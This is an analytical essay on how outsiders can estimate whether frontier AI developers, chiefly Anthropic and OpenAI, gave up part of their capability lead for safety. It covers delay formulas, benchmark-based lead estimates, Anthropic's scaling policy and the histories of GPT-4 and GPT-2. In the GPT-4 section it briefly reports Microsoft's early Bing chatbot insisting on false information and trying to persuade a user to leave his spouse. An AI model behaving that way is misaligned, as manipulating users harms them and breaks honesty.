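# Measuring whether a frontier AI lab spent its lead on safety

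## What it means to spend a lead on safety

In October 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that his company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (reported in Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*, The Next Web). He was referring to Mythos, a class of models that Anthropic first had in February but did not make generally available until June, when stronger safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks were ready.

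Anthropic is one of a few frontier developers, companies whose best models are at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. When one of these companies gets ahead, it can sell something customers can't buy elsewhere until a rival matches its model. If it holds the model back to make it safer, it loses some of that time and may reasonably want credit for the loss. Outsiders can't easily measure whether it deserves that credit, because most of the relevant dates and decisions are private.

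A claim like Amodei's combines four claims: the developer had a lead, it gave up part of that lead, it did so for the sake of safety, and it used the time for safety work. Any of these can be false while the others are true, so each needs its own evidence.

Showing that a lab had a lead requires a measure on which its model was ahead and the date a rival caught up. The word "lead" is also ambiguous. Amodei (2026) repeated the claim in broader terms a month later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". A commercial lead might consist of customers or contracts, and a company can have one without having the best model.

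Showing that the developer gave something up requires a reason to think it could have released the model sooner. A developer that releases a model as soon as its product and servers are ready has given up nothing, however long the preparation took.

The motive for a delay is harder to establish. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) accepts that the decisions Amodei listed, including the Mythos delay, came at substantial cost to Anthropic. But he thinks other legitimate considerations, some of them not obvious to the public, forced several of those decisions, though he does not say which. Suppose a developer had a safety reason to wait eight weeks but would also lack enough chips to serve its customers for the first six. Only the last two weeks would count as time given up for safety, even if everyone involved sincerely cared about the risk.

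A delay meant to improve safety may not make anything safer. Evidence that it helped would be a safeguard the developer built during the delay, or a fault that testers found and engineers then fixed. A delay with another cause can also improve safety, as when a company waits for chips and its safety staff use the time well.

### From training run to release

Developers train a model in stages. Pretraining is the initial large training run, in which the model learns from a very large body of text and other data. Post-training is the later tuning that makes the model usable and better behaved. Developers save versions of the model, called checkpoints, during training, and testers often receive one of these instead of the finished model. Testing overlaps with post-training, and a bad result can lead the developer to do more post-training.

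The developer also begins to use the model for its own work. This internal deployment can start well before the public has access. Anthropic treats it as a separate step. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes notes on unreleased models and a section on the review that comes before internal deployment. Release comes last and may be gradual. Before June, for example, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use Mythos.

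A developer has a model before releasing it, so its lead can be measured in two ways. The release lead is the time from when a developer releases a model to when a rival first releases one that matches it. The internal lead is the time from when the developer first has the model in-house to when a rival first has a match in-house, whether or not either model has been released. Suppose one company has a model in January and releases it in May, while its rival has an equal model in April and releases it in June. The internal lead is three months and the release lead is one month.

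Holding back a release shortens a developer's release lead but may leave its internal lead untouched, since its researchers can keep using the model. This matters more as models do more of the research. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude models could by August 2026 complete most of a task from a high-level instruction, with human oversight, in about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. A developer in that position could give up months of sales and very little of its research advantage, so whether it has "spent its lead" depends on whether one means the release lead or the internal lead.

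### The accounting

The idea of treating a lead and safety as quantities that a developer trades against each other goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. For a single model, the trade needs four terms:

- t is the date on which the model's training ends.
- b is the ordinary preparation time, the days that the developer would have needed after t with no extra caution, for tuning, product work and serving capacity.
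- r is the date of the actual release.
- m is the date on which a rival releases a match.

With no extra caution the developer would have released on t + b. The release lead it would then have had is

L = m − (t + b)

and the safety delay, the time that it added in order to reduce risk, is

D = r − (t + b).

The share of the lead spent is D / L.

In an invented example, a model finishes training on 1 January, which is day 0. The developer needs 60 days of ordinary preparation, so it could release the model on day 60, but it waits until day 120 (1 May). A rival matches the model on day 181 (1 July). D is therefore 60 days (day 60 to day 120) and L is 121 days (day 60 to day 181), so the developer has spent just under half of its lead.

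Now change one thing. Say that the developer's servers would not have been ready until day 90. The public sees the same release on the same day and the same rival two months later, but D is now 30 days and L is 91, and the share falls to a third. Other values of b give a wide range of answers:

| Ordinary preparation time b | Safety delay D | Lead without delay L | Share spent |
|---|---|---|---|
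| 0 days | 120 days | 181 days | 66% |
| 30 days | 90 days | 151 days | 60% |
| 60 days | 60 days | 121 days | 50% |
| 90 days | 30 days | 91 days | 33% |
| 120 days | 0 days | 61 days | 0% |

In every row L exceeds D by 61 days. This difference, m − r, is the release lead the developer actually had. Outsiders can see it, but not how much longer the lead would have been without the delay. The share also falls faster as b grows. The first 60 days of preparation time lower it by 16 percentage points, and the next 60 lower it by the remaining 50. An error in b therefore changes the share most when the true delay was short.

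People can easily set b to zero without noticing. According to the headline over Constantin's report, Anthropic held Mythos back "for four months for safety", which is the whole interval from February to June. The safety delay would be four months only if Anthropic could have released the model on the day it first had it.

An outsider can observe only some of these dates. The release date r is public, though people may disagree about whether early access for a few partners counts. The match date m is public too, once somebody has decided what counts as a match, but a rival can draw level on one skill long before it does so on others. (Constantin notes that Anthropic itself said in October that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos at exploiting software flaws.) Benchmark estimates can narrow m down, but they don't remove the need for judgment. The end of training, t, is often private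 and a bit arbitrary, since post-training can go on until shortly before release. This matters little because t and b enter the formulas only as a sum, so anyone who dates the end of training earlier has to allow more preparation time after it. That sum is the date on which the developer would have released the model if nobody had worried about safety. Even people inside the company can only estimate it, because that release never happened.

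One also cannot get D by adding up the days the developer spent on safety tests, because a three-week test that runs while engineers are still setting up servers causes no delay.

Another problem is that m may depend on r. The formula for L uses the date on which the rival did catch up and assumes that an earlier release would not have changed it. But an earlier release might have sped the rival up, since a rival can study a released model or hurry because customers are leaving. If a release on day 60 would have moved the invented rival's match from day 181 to day 151, the lead without delay was only 91 days, and the 60-day wait used two thirds of it instead of half. The delay might also have sped the rival up. If the rival rushed because it saw a chance to get ahead, and would otherwise have taken until day 211, the lead was 151 days and the wait used 40% of it.

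Theory does not settle which of these to expect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing developers and finds that when one slows to the pace they would choose jointly, the other two slow only part of the way to that pace. That would make m later than it would be without the restraint. But Gan models the pace of research, not release dates, and adds that the rivals' response depends on how the commercial prize is structured.

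A developer that waits past m has spent more than its whole lead, so the ratio is above one. If the rival would have been first anyway, L is zero or negative, and the developer has no lead to spend. The developer may still have lost a lot by being cautious, for example in sales, but that loss doesn't count as lead spent.

### Spending that the release date does not capture

A developer can also spend its lead by postponing a training run. The accounting above misses this because the postponement moves t itself. If the hypothetical developer starts training 60 days late for safety reasons and then releases the model as fast as it can, D is zero. Counting the postponement requires measuring from the date training would otherwise have ended, which is also counterfactual.

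A lab can also spend its lead by moving computing power or staff from capability research to safety. BusinessToday reports that Anthropic put the safety share of its AI research computing at around 6% in one week of July 2026 and described the figure as conservative. Converting such a share into months of lead requires a model of how the pace of research depends on computing power. Gan's illustrative model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In it, a developer that cuts research from 50% to 25% of its computing power takes 22.1 months to get through the period instead of 18. Halving the share adds only about four months because the developer's stock of chips keeps growing and because, in the model, quadrupling the computing power only doubles the pace. The delay would be different under other assumptions.

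### A promise that depends on the lead

The size of a lead matters partly because Anthropic has made a promise that depends on it in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, regardless of what its rivals did.

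Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed this approach. Its introduction argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change, argued in *responsible scaling policy v3* that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its commitments. He conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic had promised to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

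The new promise, in an appendix on competitors, applies only if two conditions hold, so it is narrower than "Anthropic will pause if it is ahead". First, Anthropic must have developed, or be about to develop, a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that bear on international security. Its working test for this is whether the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Second, Anthropic must have "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". If both hold, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and will delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

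Anthropic also promises to delay, even without a lead, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that the risk is contained, and if its own precautions fall short of theirs. Since version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from April, it has also stated that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate, but an outsider cannot check a company's conduct against a freedom to pause. The wording of the lead condition is unchanged in version 3.4, from July.

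The lead condition is also hard to check, because Anthropic doesn't say how many months count as "significant" and the test is what the company believes. If s is the shortest lead that Anthropic would call significant, the longest delay the promise covers is L − s. For the invented developer with a lead of 121 days, that is 61 days if s is 60 and 31 days if s is 90. Anthropic would also have to work this out in advance, using a forecast of m instead of the real date. The condition concerns what competitors will soon *develop*, so it depends on the internal lead, which outsiders see least of.

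In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time, and concludes that it rests entirely on trust. That seems right about its legal force, but a published condition still gives outsiders something definite to hold the company to, provided they can estimate the lead.

They may need to soon. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 with the US securities regulator. In it, Anthropic said it had determined that it met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, the one that version 3.0 ties to "highly capable" models. Anthropic based this on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the document published with a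 model to describe its tests and safeguards) that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain.

The crossing may even have come earlier. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it is plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July were already past the company's early-warning threshold. METR is an external evaluator, an outside organisation that tests developers' models, and it had extensive non-public data for the review. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. So the part of the condition about Anthropic's own models may already hold, or nearly hold. It is unclear whether the part about competitors holds, and outsiders have little besides released models to judge it by.

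## Estimating the lead from public results

An outsider can estimate how long a developer stayed ahead from the release dates and test scores of its models and its competitors' models. The outsider puts every model on a single capability scale and then draws a line for each developer showing the best score among the models it had released by each date. The horizontal distance between two lines at a given score is the time between the dates when the two developers first reached it. This is the release lead at that score, m − r in the notation above, which is the lead that remained after any safety delay.

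### Putting models on one scale

The scale is the hard part because tests of AI models don't stay useful for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule) tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models all score near the top. This can happen faster. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that models took six months to go from struggling to beat the video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty.

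The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one score for each model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some of the company's safety researchers worked on the paper, but Epoch describes the index as its own independent product.

The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Different models have taken different benchmarks, but the sets overlap enough for Epoch to work out which benchmarks are harder, and so how much a given score is worth. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. For a model with capability c, on a benchmark with difficulty h and slope α, the expected score is

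1 / (1 + e^(−α(c − h))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. In Epoch's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty (145.4) but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

The formula can also estimate a model's capability from its score on a single benchmark. A model that scores 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI gets a capability of about 150 from either result. Scoring eight percentage points higher would raise the estimate from ARC-AGI alone by about two ECI points and the estimate from WeirdML alone by about four, because on a shallow benchmark a small change in score corresponds to a large change in capability.

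Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It uses only benchmark scores, so no assumption about developers, release dates or computing power affects the ranking. It reports each model's range of plausible values as an average and a 90% interval, and sets the units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the Bayesian version gives better-justified uncertainty and lets Epoch compare models directly. A lead estimate needs direct comparison because the scores of two models tested on the same benchmarks share some errors, so the difference between them can be more certain than either score.

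Some of the scores come from developers' own reports, and Epoch AI acknowledges that developers might select flattering ones. It tries to reduce the effect of this selection by including its own test runs and results from independent leaderboards, which appear whatever the outcome.

### Who led, and for how long

In autumn 2026 the three largest US developers overtook one another within weeks. The table uses the scores Mantell and Stewart gave on 23 October and counts Claude Fable 5.1 as the first Anthropic model to score 166.

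| ECI score | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 166 | 1 September (Claude Fable 5.1) | 3 September (GPT-6 Astra) | 13 October (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| 169 | 22 September (Claude Opus 5.5) | 3 September (GPT-6 Astra) | not by 23 October |

Even on one scale, which lab leads and by how much depends on the score used for the comparison. Anthropic reached a score of 166 two days before OpenAI and six weeks before Google, but OpenAI reached 169 first, 19 days before Anthropic.

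Epoch has also measured how long each model held the top score. GPT-4 led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (8 July 2026). The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

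These figures measure how long each model held first place, and a developer's lead can be longer or shorter than that. It is longer if the model loses first place to a newer one from the same company. It is shorter if the model stays in first place by only half a point, because a rival has then already matched it for practical purposes.

The record is still a useful check on claims of a long lead. Apart from GPT-4, no model up to June 2026 led for much more than three months, so a "several-month" lead like the one Amodei claimed for Mythos would be unusual. It is possible, though, because a model's tenure measures only the lead left after any delay in releasing it, and Amodei may have been counting from before the delay.

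Leads did not lengthen in the autumn. Astra led alone for 19 days before Opus 5.5 matched it. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates the release of Anthropic's next flagship, Claude Fable 5.2, to 9 November and that of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November. These two models top the ECI in Hong (2026), *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* If they are equally capable, Anthropic's lead lasted eight days.

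### Converting points to months

We can measure the lead in months by comparing dates only after the rival has caught up. Until then, we have only a gap in points, and we need a rate of progress to convert it to months. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced about 15 ECI points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before. At 15 points a year, one point takes 12/15 = 0.8 months.

Soon after Astra's release, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra a score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164, a gap of two points, or 1.6 months. By 23 October, Epoch's scores for the same models were 169 and 166, a gap of three points, or 2.4 months. Epoch explains that it fits all the data together, so a model's score may shift slightly even when nobody has tested that model again. Most of the shift here was common to both models, but the remaining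 point widened the gap by half. Comparing scores from different dates would cause a much larger error. Subtracting Fable's earlier score from Astra's October score gives five points, which would turn a lead of about two months into one of four.

The conversion also assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Epoch says that in theory it does. The essay *General capability* objects that the intervals come from modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increment as going from 85 to 100. If the objection is right, it weakens the conversion but doesn't change the dates in the table, and Astra still reached its score 19 days before Opus 5.5 did.

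In a few cases the dates are known and the conversion can be checked against them:

- After Astra's release, Anthropic's best model was two or three points behind, depending on the edition, which converts to 1.6 or 2.4 months. Anthropic caught up in 19 days.
- In early September Google's newest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 157. That was nine points below Fable 5.1, or 7.2 months. Google matched Fable 5.1 six weeks after its release.
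- Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Eight points convert to 6.4 months, but Epoch's own reading of the lag was four months.

The conversion overestimated the lead in all three cases. Three cases are too few to establish a bias, but there is reason to expect one. Developers' public scores improve in jumps, so the gap looks widest after the leader's latest jump and before the rival's next release. Google closed an estimated seven-month gap in six weeks because it already had a better model in preparation, which no outsider could test.

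### Different tests, different leaders

A general score can hide opposite results in different fields. Lee found that Fable 5.1 scored 167 on the software version of the ECI and Astra scored 164, although OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date. Epoch scales field scores to match the general index, so the leads can be compared. Astra led by about 1.6 months overall, while Fable led by about 2.4 months in software. In mathematics, Astra's 170 was a record. Field scores are less reliable than the general score, since Epoch will calculate one from as few as two benchmarks.

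The choice of field matters for claims about safety because a developer usually delays a model over a particular dangerous skill, which for Mythos was cyberattack. Mantell and Stewart list the preview version of Mythos at 165 on Epoch's cybersecurity index and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 162, both dated April 2026. At the general pace, this three-point gap is again about 2.4 months, but cybersecurity may progress at a different pace. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

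The choice of tests within a general index can matter as much. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* describes how scores changed after Astra came out on an index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Fable 5.1 first led Astra by 66 to 61. Four days later Artificial Analysis removed a saturated science test and added new criteria, and the scores became 57 to 55. Three days after that it added two more tests, and the models tied at 53. Changes to the tests had erased a five-point lead in a week. Lee, using Epoch's index, put Astra ahead.

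The tied models also differed in price. Astra cost an average of $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. If a match requires the same performance at a similar price, Fable had not matched Astra.

Scores also depend on test conditions. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, got that result with a harness (the software that connects a model to the test) that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. It got 62.7% with its standard harness, which treats all developers' models alike. Under the ECI formula, with the slope of 0.21 that Epoch estimates for ARC-AGI, the two results are 30 points apart, equivalent to two years of progress. ARC-AGI-3 may have a different slope, and no single test has that much influence on the full index. Still, anyone comparing two developers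 should use the standard harness for both, unless the harness is part of what the rival has to match.

Part of that difference arises because scores can't exceed 100%. Near that limit, tiny changes in score correspond to large changes in estimated capability, so scores there are a poor guide to which model is better. Epoch therefore includes a model only if at least four of its results fall between 10% and 90%. The best models are the most likely to have too few such results, and measuring a lead depends on them.

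METR's time horizon, another common measure, would give a good second estimate of a lead, but the newest models have reached the limit of what it can reliably measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon, so a model with twice its rival's horizon would have been about four months ahead. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the time horizon can't rank two models that are both past that point. METR put an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

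A lead on benchmarks also doesn't guarantee a lead in useful work. Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Mantell and Stewart report that Astra and Fable 5.1 roughly tied in an earlier round of 11 tasks.

### Release dates and the trend before Mythos

All of these comparisons rely on release dates, but "release" is ambiguous. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September, two weeks before the public got it, and counting from then shortens its lag behind Fable 5.1 from six weeks to four. The choice of date matters more for Mythos, which Anthropic first had in February but didn't release generally until June. Plotting it from February moves Anthropic's line four months earlier, more than twice the median time at the top.

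Another approach is to measure how far a new model scores above the trend of earlier ones. Anthropic published a chart, based on its own version of the ECI, in which its models followed a clear trend until Mythos rose above it. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that the writer Ramez Naam converted the results to Epoch's scale and compared them with other companies' models. Naam concluded that Mythos rose above Anthropic's trend but not the industry's. Earlier Claude models had scored well below OpenAI's, and Mythos was narrowly ahead. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether Naam's analysis was meaningful.

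There is at least one reason to doubt the conversion. According to notes titled *Epoch AI* on Anthropic's model card, Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link these benchmarks to the public data, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

Mowshowitz thinks the comparison is meaningful, but that the right one is between Mythos and earlier Claude models. If the ECI has tended to understate Claude models' abilities, it presumably understates Mythos's too, so a high score is evidence of a real jump. He attributes the jump to Anthropic's renewed ability to train larger models.

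Mowshowitz's comparison seems better for judging what a jump implies about Anthropic's future models, but it is the wrong one for measuring a lead, because a company can break its own trend by catching up. The lead depends on the distance to the best rival, which was small if Naam's conversion is sound. Mowshowitz's argument still allows for a larger lead than the ECI shows, if the index underrates Claude models in general.

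### Open-weight and Chinese models

In May 2026, Epoch estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January on the general index. This estimate assumes that benchmark scores mean the same for open-weight models as for the models they trail. Epoch has doubts about this because some evidence suggests that open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively. If they do, the true lag is longer.

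The lag in cybersecurity looks longer as well. Mantell and Stewart put it at six to seven months. The best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's models of March (157) and April (162). But they count back from October rather than from GLM-5.3's release, so their figure includes the time the model had already been available, and a lag counted this way grows every day until the next open-weight release. m − r requires the time from a closed model's release to its open-weight match, which would be shorter.

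Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

Amodei gave his own estimates on 30 November 2026, while announcing a delay to Anthropic's next training run. According to WPXI, he said that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. "Rarely more than" describes an upper limit, so it is compatible with an average lag of four months. Chinese models are also a different group from open-weight ones, since some, such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, are closed. Amodei's access to Anthropic's unreleased models may inform his figures, but WPXI does not report how he measured the gaps. He cited them as a reason to consider a six-week delay substantial, and a shorter lead makes the same delay look larger.

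A leader's current lead can differ from the time a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival but that the rival would need about a year to catch up. Both estimates can be right if the rival progresses more slowly. At two thirds of the leader's pace, it would need twelve months to cover what the leader covered in eight. An outsider who used the four to eight months as the length of a safe pause would be assuming that the rival moves as fast as the leader did.

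Which lag to use depends on the developer's claim. A developer that says it gave up sales should be compared with the first rival to sell an equal model. If it says it held a model back to prevent misuse, the open-weight lag matters more, because once an equal open-weight model is released, anyone can use the capability without the developer's safeguards.

### How much error to allow

At 15 points a year, the two-point gap between Astra and Fable 5.1 is a lead of 1.6 months. The open-weight figures, 8 points in four months, imply a pace of 24 points a year, which would make the lead one month. If the gap is off by one point in either direction, the size of the change in Epoch's re-estimation, the lead could be anywhere from half a month (one point at the faster pace) to 2.4 months (three points at the slower pace). A two-point error would widen that range to between zero and 3.2 months. A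 reasonable estimate is that OpenAI led in general capability by one to two months, give or take about a month and a half, and was probably behind in software.

That margin is about as large as a typical lead. Public scores can therefore provide evidence against a claim that one US developer was half a year ahead of the others in general capability, but they can't distinguish a lead of three weeks from one of two months. They are more useful for open-weight models, whose lag of four to seven months is clearly distinguishable from zero.

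Uncertainty about the length of the lead also makes the share spent uncertain. The hypothetical developer in the previous section spent 60 days of a 121-day lead. If the date when the rival matched it is uncertain by 45 days either way, the lead would have been between 76 and 166 days without the delay, and the share spent was between 36% and 79%, even if the ordinary preparation time is known exactly.

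## The time between training and release

Public test scores measure the lead a developer had left when it released a model. Outsiders can start estimating how much lead it had already given up from the training-to-release gap, r − t. This gap is the sum of the ordinary preparation time b and the safety delay D, so D can't be longer than the gap.

### Where the dates come from

The release date is public, so the hard part is dating the end of training. The best source is usually the developer's system card. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* dates the end of GPT-4's training to August 2022. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview instead gives a date for internal availability. According to Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, an early version was available inside the company from 24 February 2026. Staff can use a checkpoint while training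 continues, so a model's first internal use may come before its training ends.

Company statements made years later tend to be vaguer, often naming only a season. Leaks and sightings by users show that a model existed by a certain day, so they can prove a gap was long but not that it was short. Legal filings may help in the future. Delaney and colleagues note that laws in California and New York require frontier developers to report on the risks of using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. If such a report names a model and becomes public, it could date the model's first internal use to within a quarter, which is still imprecise when the gap is only six weeks.

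"End of training" can mean the end of pretraining, the end of the main post-training, or the day engineers saved the last checkpoint before release. For GPT-4, August 2022 almost certainly means the end of pretraining, because OpenAI went on tuning the model for months. It ran internal tests on the release version on 10 March 2023, four days before the launch. GPT-4's gap was therefore more than six months if counted from the end of pretraining, but it may have been under a week if counted from the last checkpoint.

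Measuring the gap between training and release from the last checkpoint can miss delay caused by safety work. If a developer spends two extra months training a model to refuse dangerous requests, those months come before the last checkpoint, so the gap excludes them. The gap is a safe upper limit on the delay only if it starts before any safety work that might have held up the release.

### GPT-4

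OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The gap was between 195 and 225 days, or 6.4 to 7.4 months, depending on which day in August 2022 training finished.

OpenAI has described this period in more than one way. On a page about its approach to safety, it wrote that after training it spent "more than 6 months" making the model safer and more aligned. People who quoted the system card soon after the launch gave its figure as eight months of "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration". A version on OpenAI's website gives six months for the same work, so the company seems to have revised the figure. Six months is consistent with training ending on any day in August, but eight requires counting August and March as full months or including earlier work. OpenAI did test some checkpoints earlier.

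Neither figure measures how long safety work delayed the release. Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, told reporters that the company had spent about six months after pretraining on making GPT-4 both safer and easier to use, according to Fortune (2023). One method, training on people's feedback about the model's answers, served both purposes and also made the model more accurate. OpenAI reported in its launch post that the pretrained model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 at telling facts from tempting falsehoods, but that the difference was large after post-training, so even a company with no interest in safety would have wanted much of this work done.

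In online forum discussions about AI safety, several commenters argued that most of the gap was spent on ordinary tuning. Every model needs tuning after pretraining, and outside experts could test GPT-4 during that work, so the testing might have added little or no delay. Their main evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which opened to some users in February 2023. Microsoft later confirmed that the chatbot had been running an early version of GPT-4 for the five weeks before GPT-4's launch (Fortune, 2023). The chatbot sometimes insisted on false information, and it tried to persuade a user to leave his spouse. If GPT-4 still behaved like that in February, it probably wasn't ready for release the previous autumn.

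This evidence is weaker because Microsoft may have tuned its copy separately, and there are conflicting accounts of how it did so. OpenAI's standard for release was also modest at the time. Users could easily get around ChatGPT's restrictions when it launched in November 2022, and one commenter thought OpenAI could have tuned GPT-4 about as well by then. Another replied that GPT-3.5 was too incoherent to keep up a hostile attitude, so the same faults mattered more in GPT-4.

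The main reply to the ordinary-tuning argument is that OpenAI documented safety work from the beginning. It began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually worked with more than 50. They tried early versions of the model and later ones with safeguards still in development, and OpenAI used their findings to retrain the model, according to the Financial Times (2023). This is good evidence that OpenAI used the time for safety, but it doesn't establish that the work delayed the launch, since, as one commenter observed, OpenAI could have described all of a twelve-month wait in the same words.

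OpenAI also wrote in the system card that it took the six months partly because it was concerned that GPT-4 would speed up a race between developers. Forecasters it recruited predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this effect. OpenAI launched in March anyway and did not say whether the forecasts affected the date.

Microsoft released GPT-4 before OpenAI did, which allows a rare comparison with a less patient company. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Lokmat Times, OpenAI warned Microsoft against putting the model into Bing too early, and Microsoft went ahead. If OpenAI would otherwise have launched at the same time as Bing, its safety delay was about five weeks and the remaining 160 to 190 days were ordinary preparation.

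Some of the public may have used GPT-4 even earlier. A New Yorker investigation, as summarised by Madhyamam, found that Microsoft had tested the model in Bing in India without clearance from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. On 23 November 2022 a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum about an abusive chatbot called Sydney, but Microsoft attributed Sydney to earlier models (Fortune, 2023). If that chatbot was running GPT-4, Microsoft had given users access to the model within four months of the end of pretraining.

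GPT-4 then held first place for about a year. If we count that year as its release lead, a five-week delay used about 9% of the lead OpenAI would otherwise have had. A delay as long as the whole gap between training and release would have used 35% to 38%. The 9% figure seems closer to the truth, because much of the tuning made the product better as well as safer. The true share could be even lower if concern for its reputation alone would have kept OpenAI from launching a chatbot like Bing's.

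### GPT-2 and the first Claude

The delay is easier to measure for GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, because the full model already existed when OpenAI announced it in February 2019. OpenAI planned to release it as downloadable files, which required no product or servers, so b was close to zero.

OpenAI instead released the model in stages. It began with a version of 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size), followed by versions of 355 million in May and 774 million in August, according to OpenAI's timeline. The full version, with 1.5 billion, came out on 5 November, according to a history by Aalto University. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) gives the purpose as allowing time between releases to analyse risks and benefits. OpenAI adopted this plan only in May, some months after it first withheld the model,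 and some researchers dismissed the withholding as a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review.

OpenAI and its partners used the time for research. In a Cornell University survey, people gave text from the full GPT-2 model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version half its size. OpenAI wrote that the small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. Another partner found that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, although OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by November.

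By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters, so OpenAI's internal lead was gone. Other developers released larger models between August and November, but OpenAI kept to its plan so that others could learn from a complete staged release. If any of those models counts as a match for GPT-2, OpenAI's release lead would have been six to nine months without the delay. OpenAI waited about nine months, so it spent all of that lead and may have exceeded it by as much as three months.

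Anthropic's first Claude model is harder to date. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of deploying it publicly. It launched Claude in March 2023, between nine months and a year later.

In a February 2026 podcast interview reported by NDTV, Amodei described the decision differently. He said that Anthropic had held Claude back for fear of starting an arms race, that this had probably gained the world a few months, and that Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI as a result. The two explanations are compatible, but he gave the second more than three years after the decision, when he had a reputation for restraint to defend.

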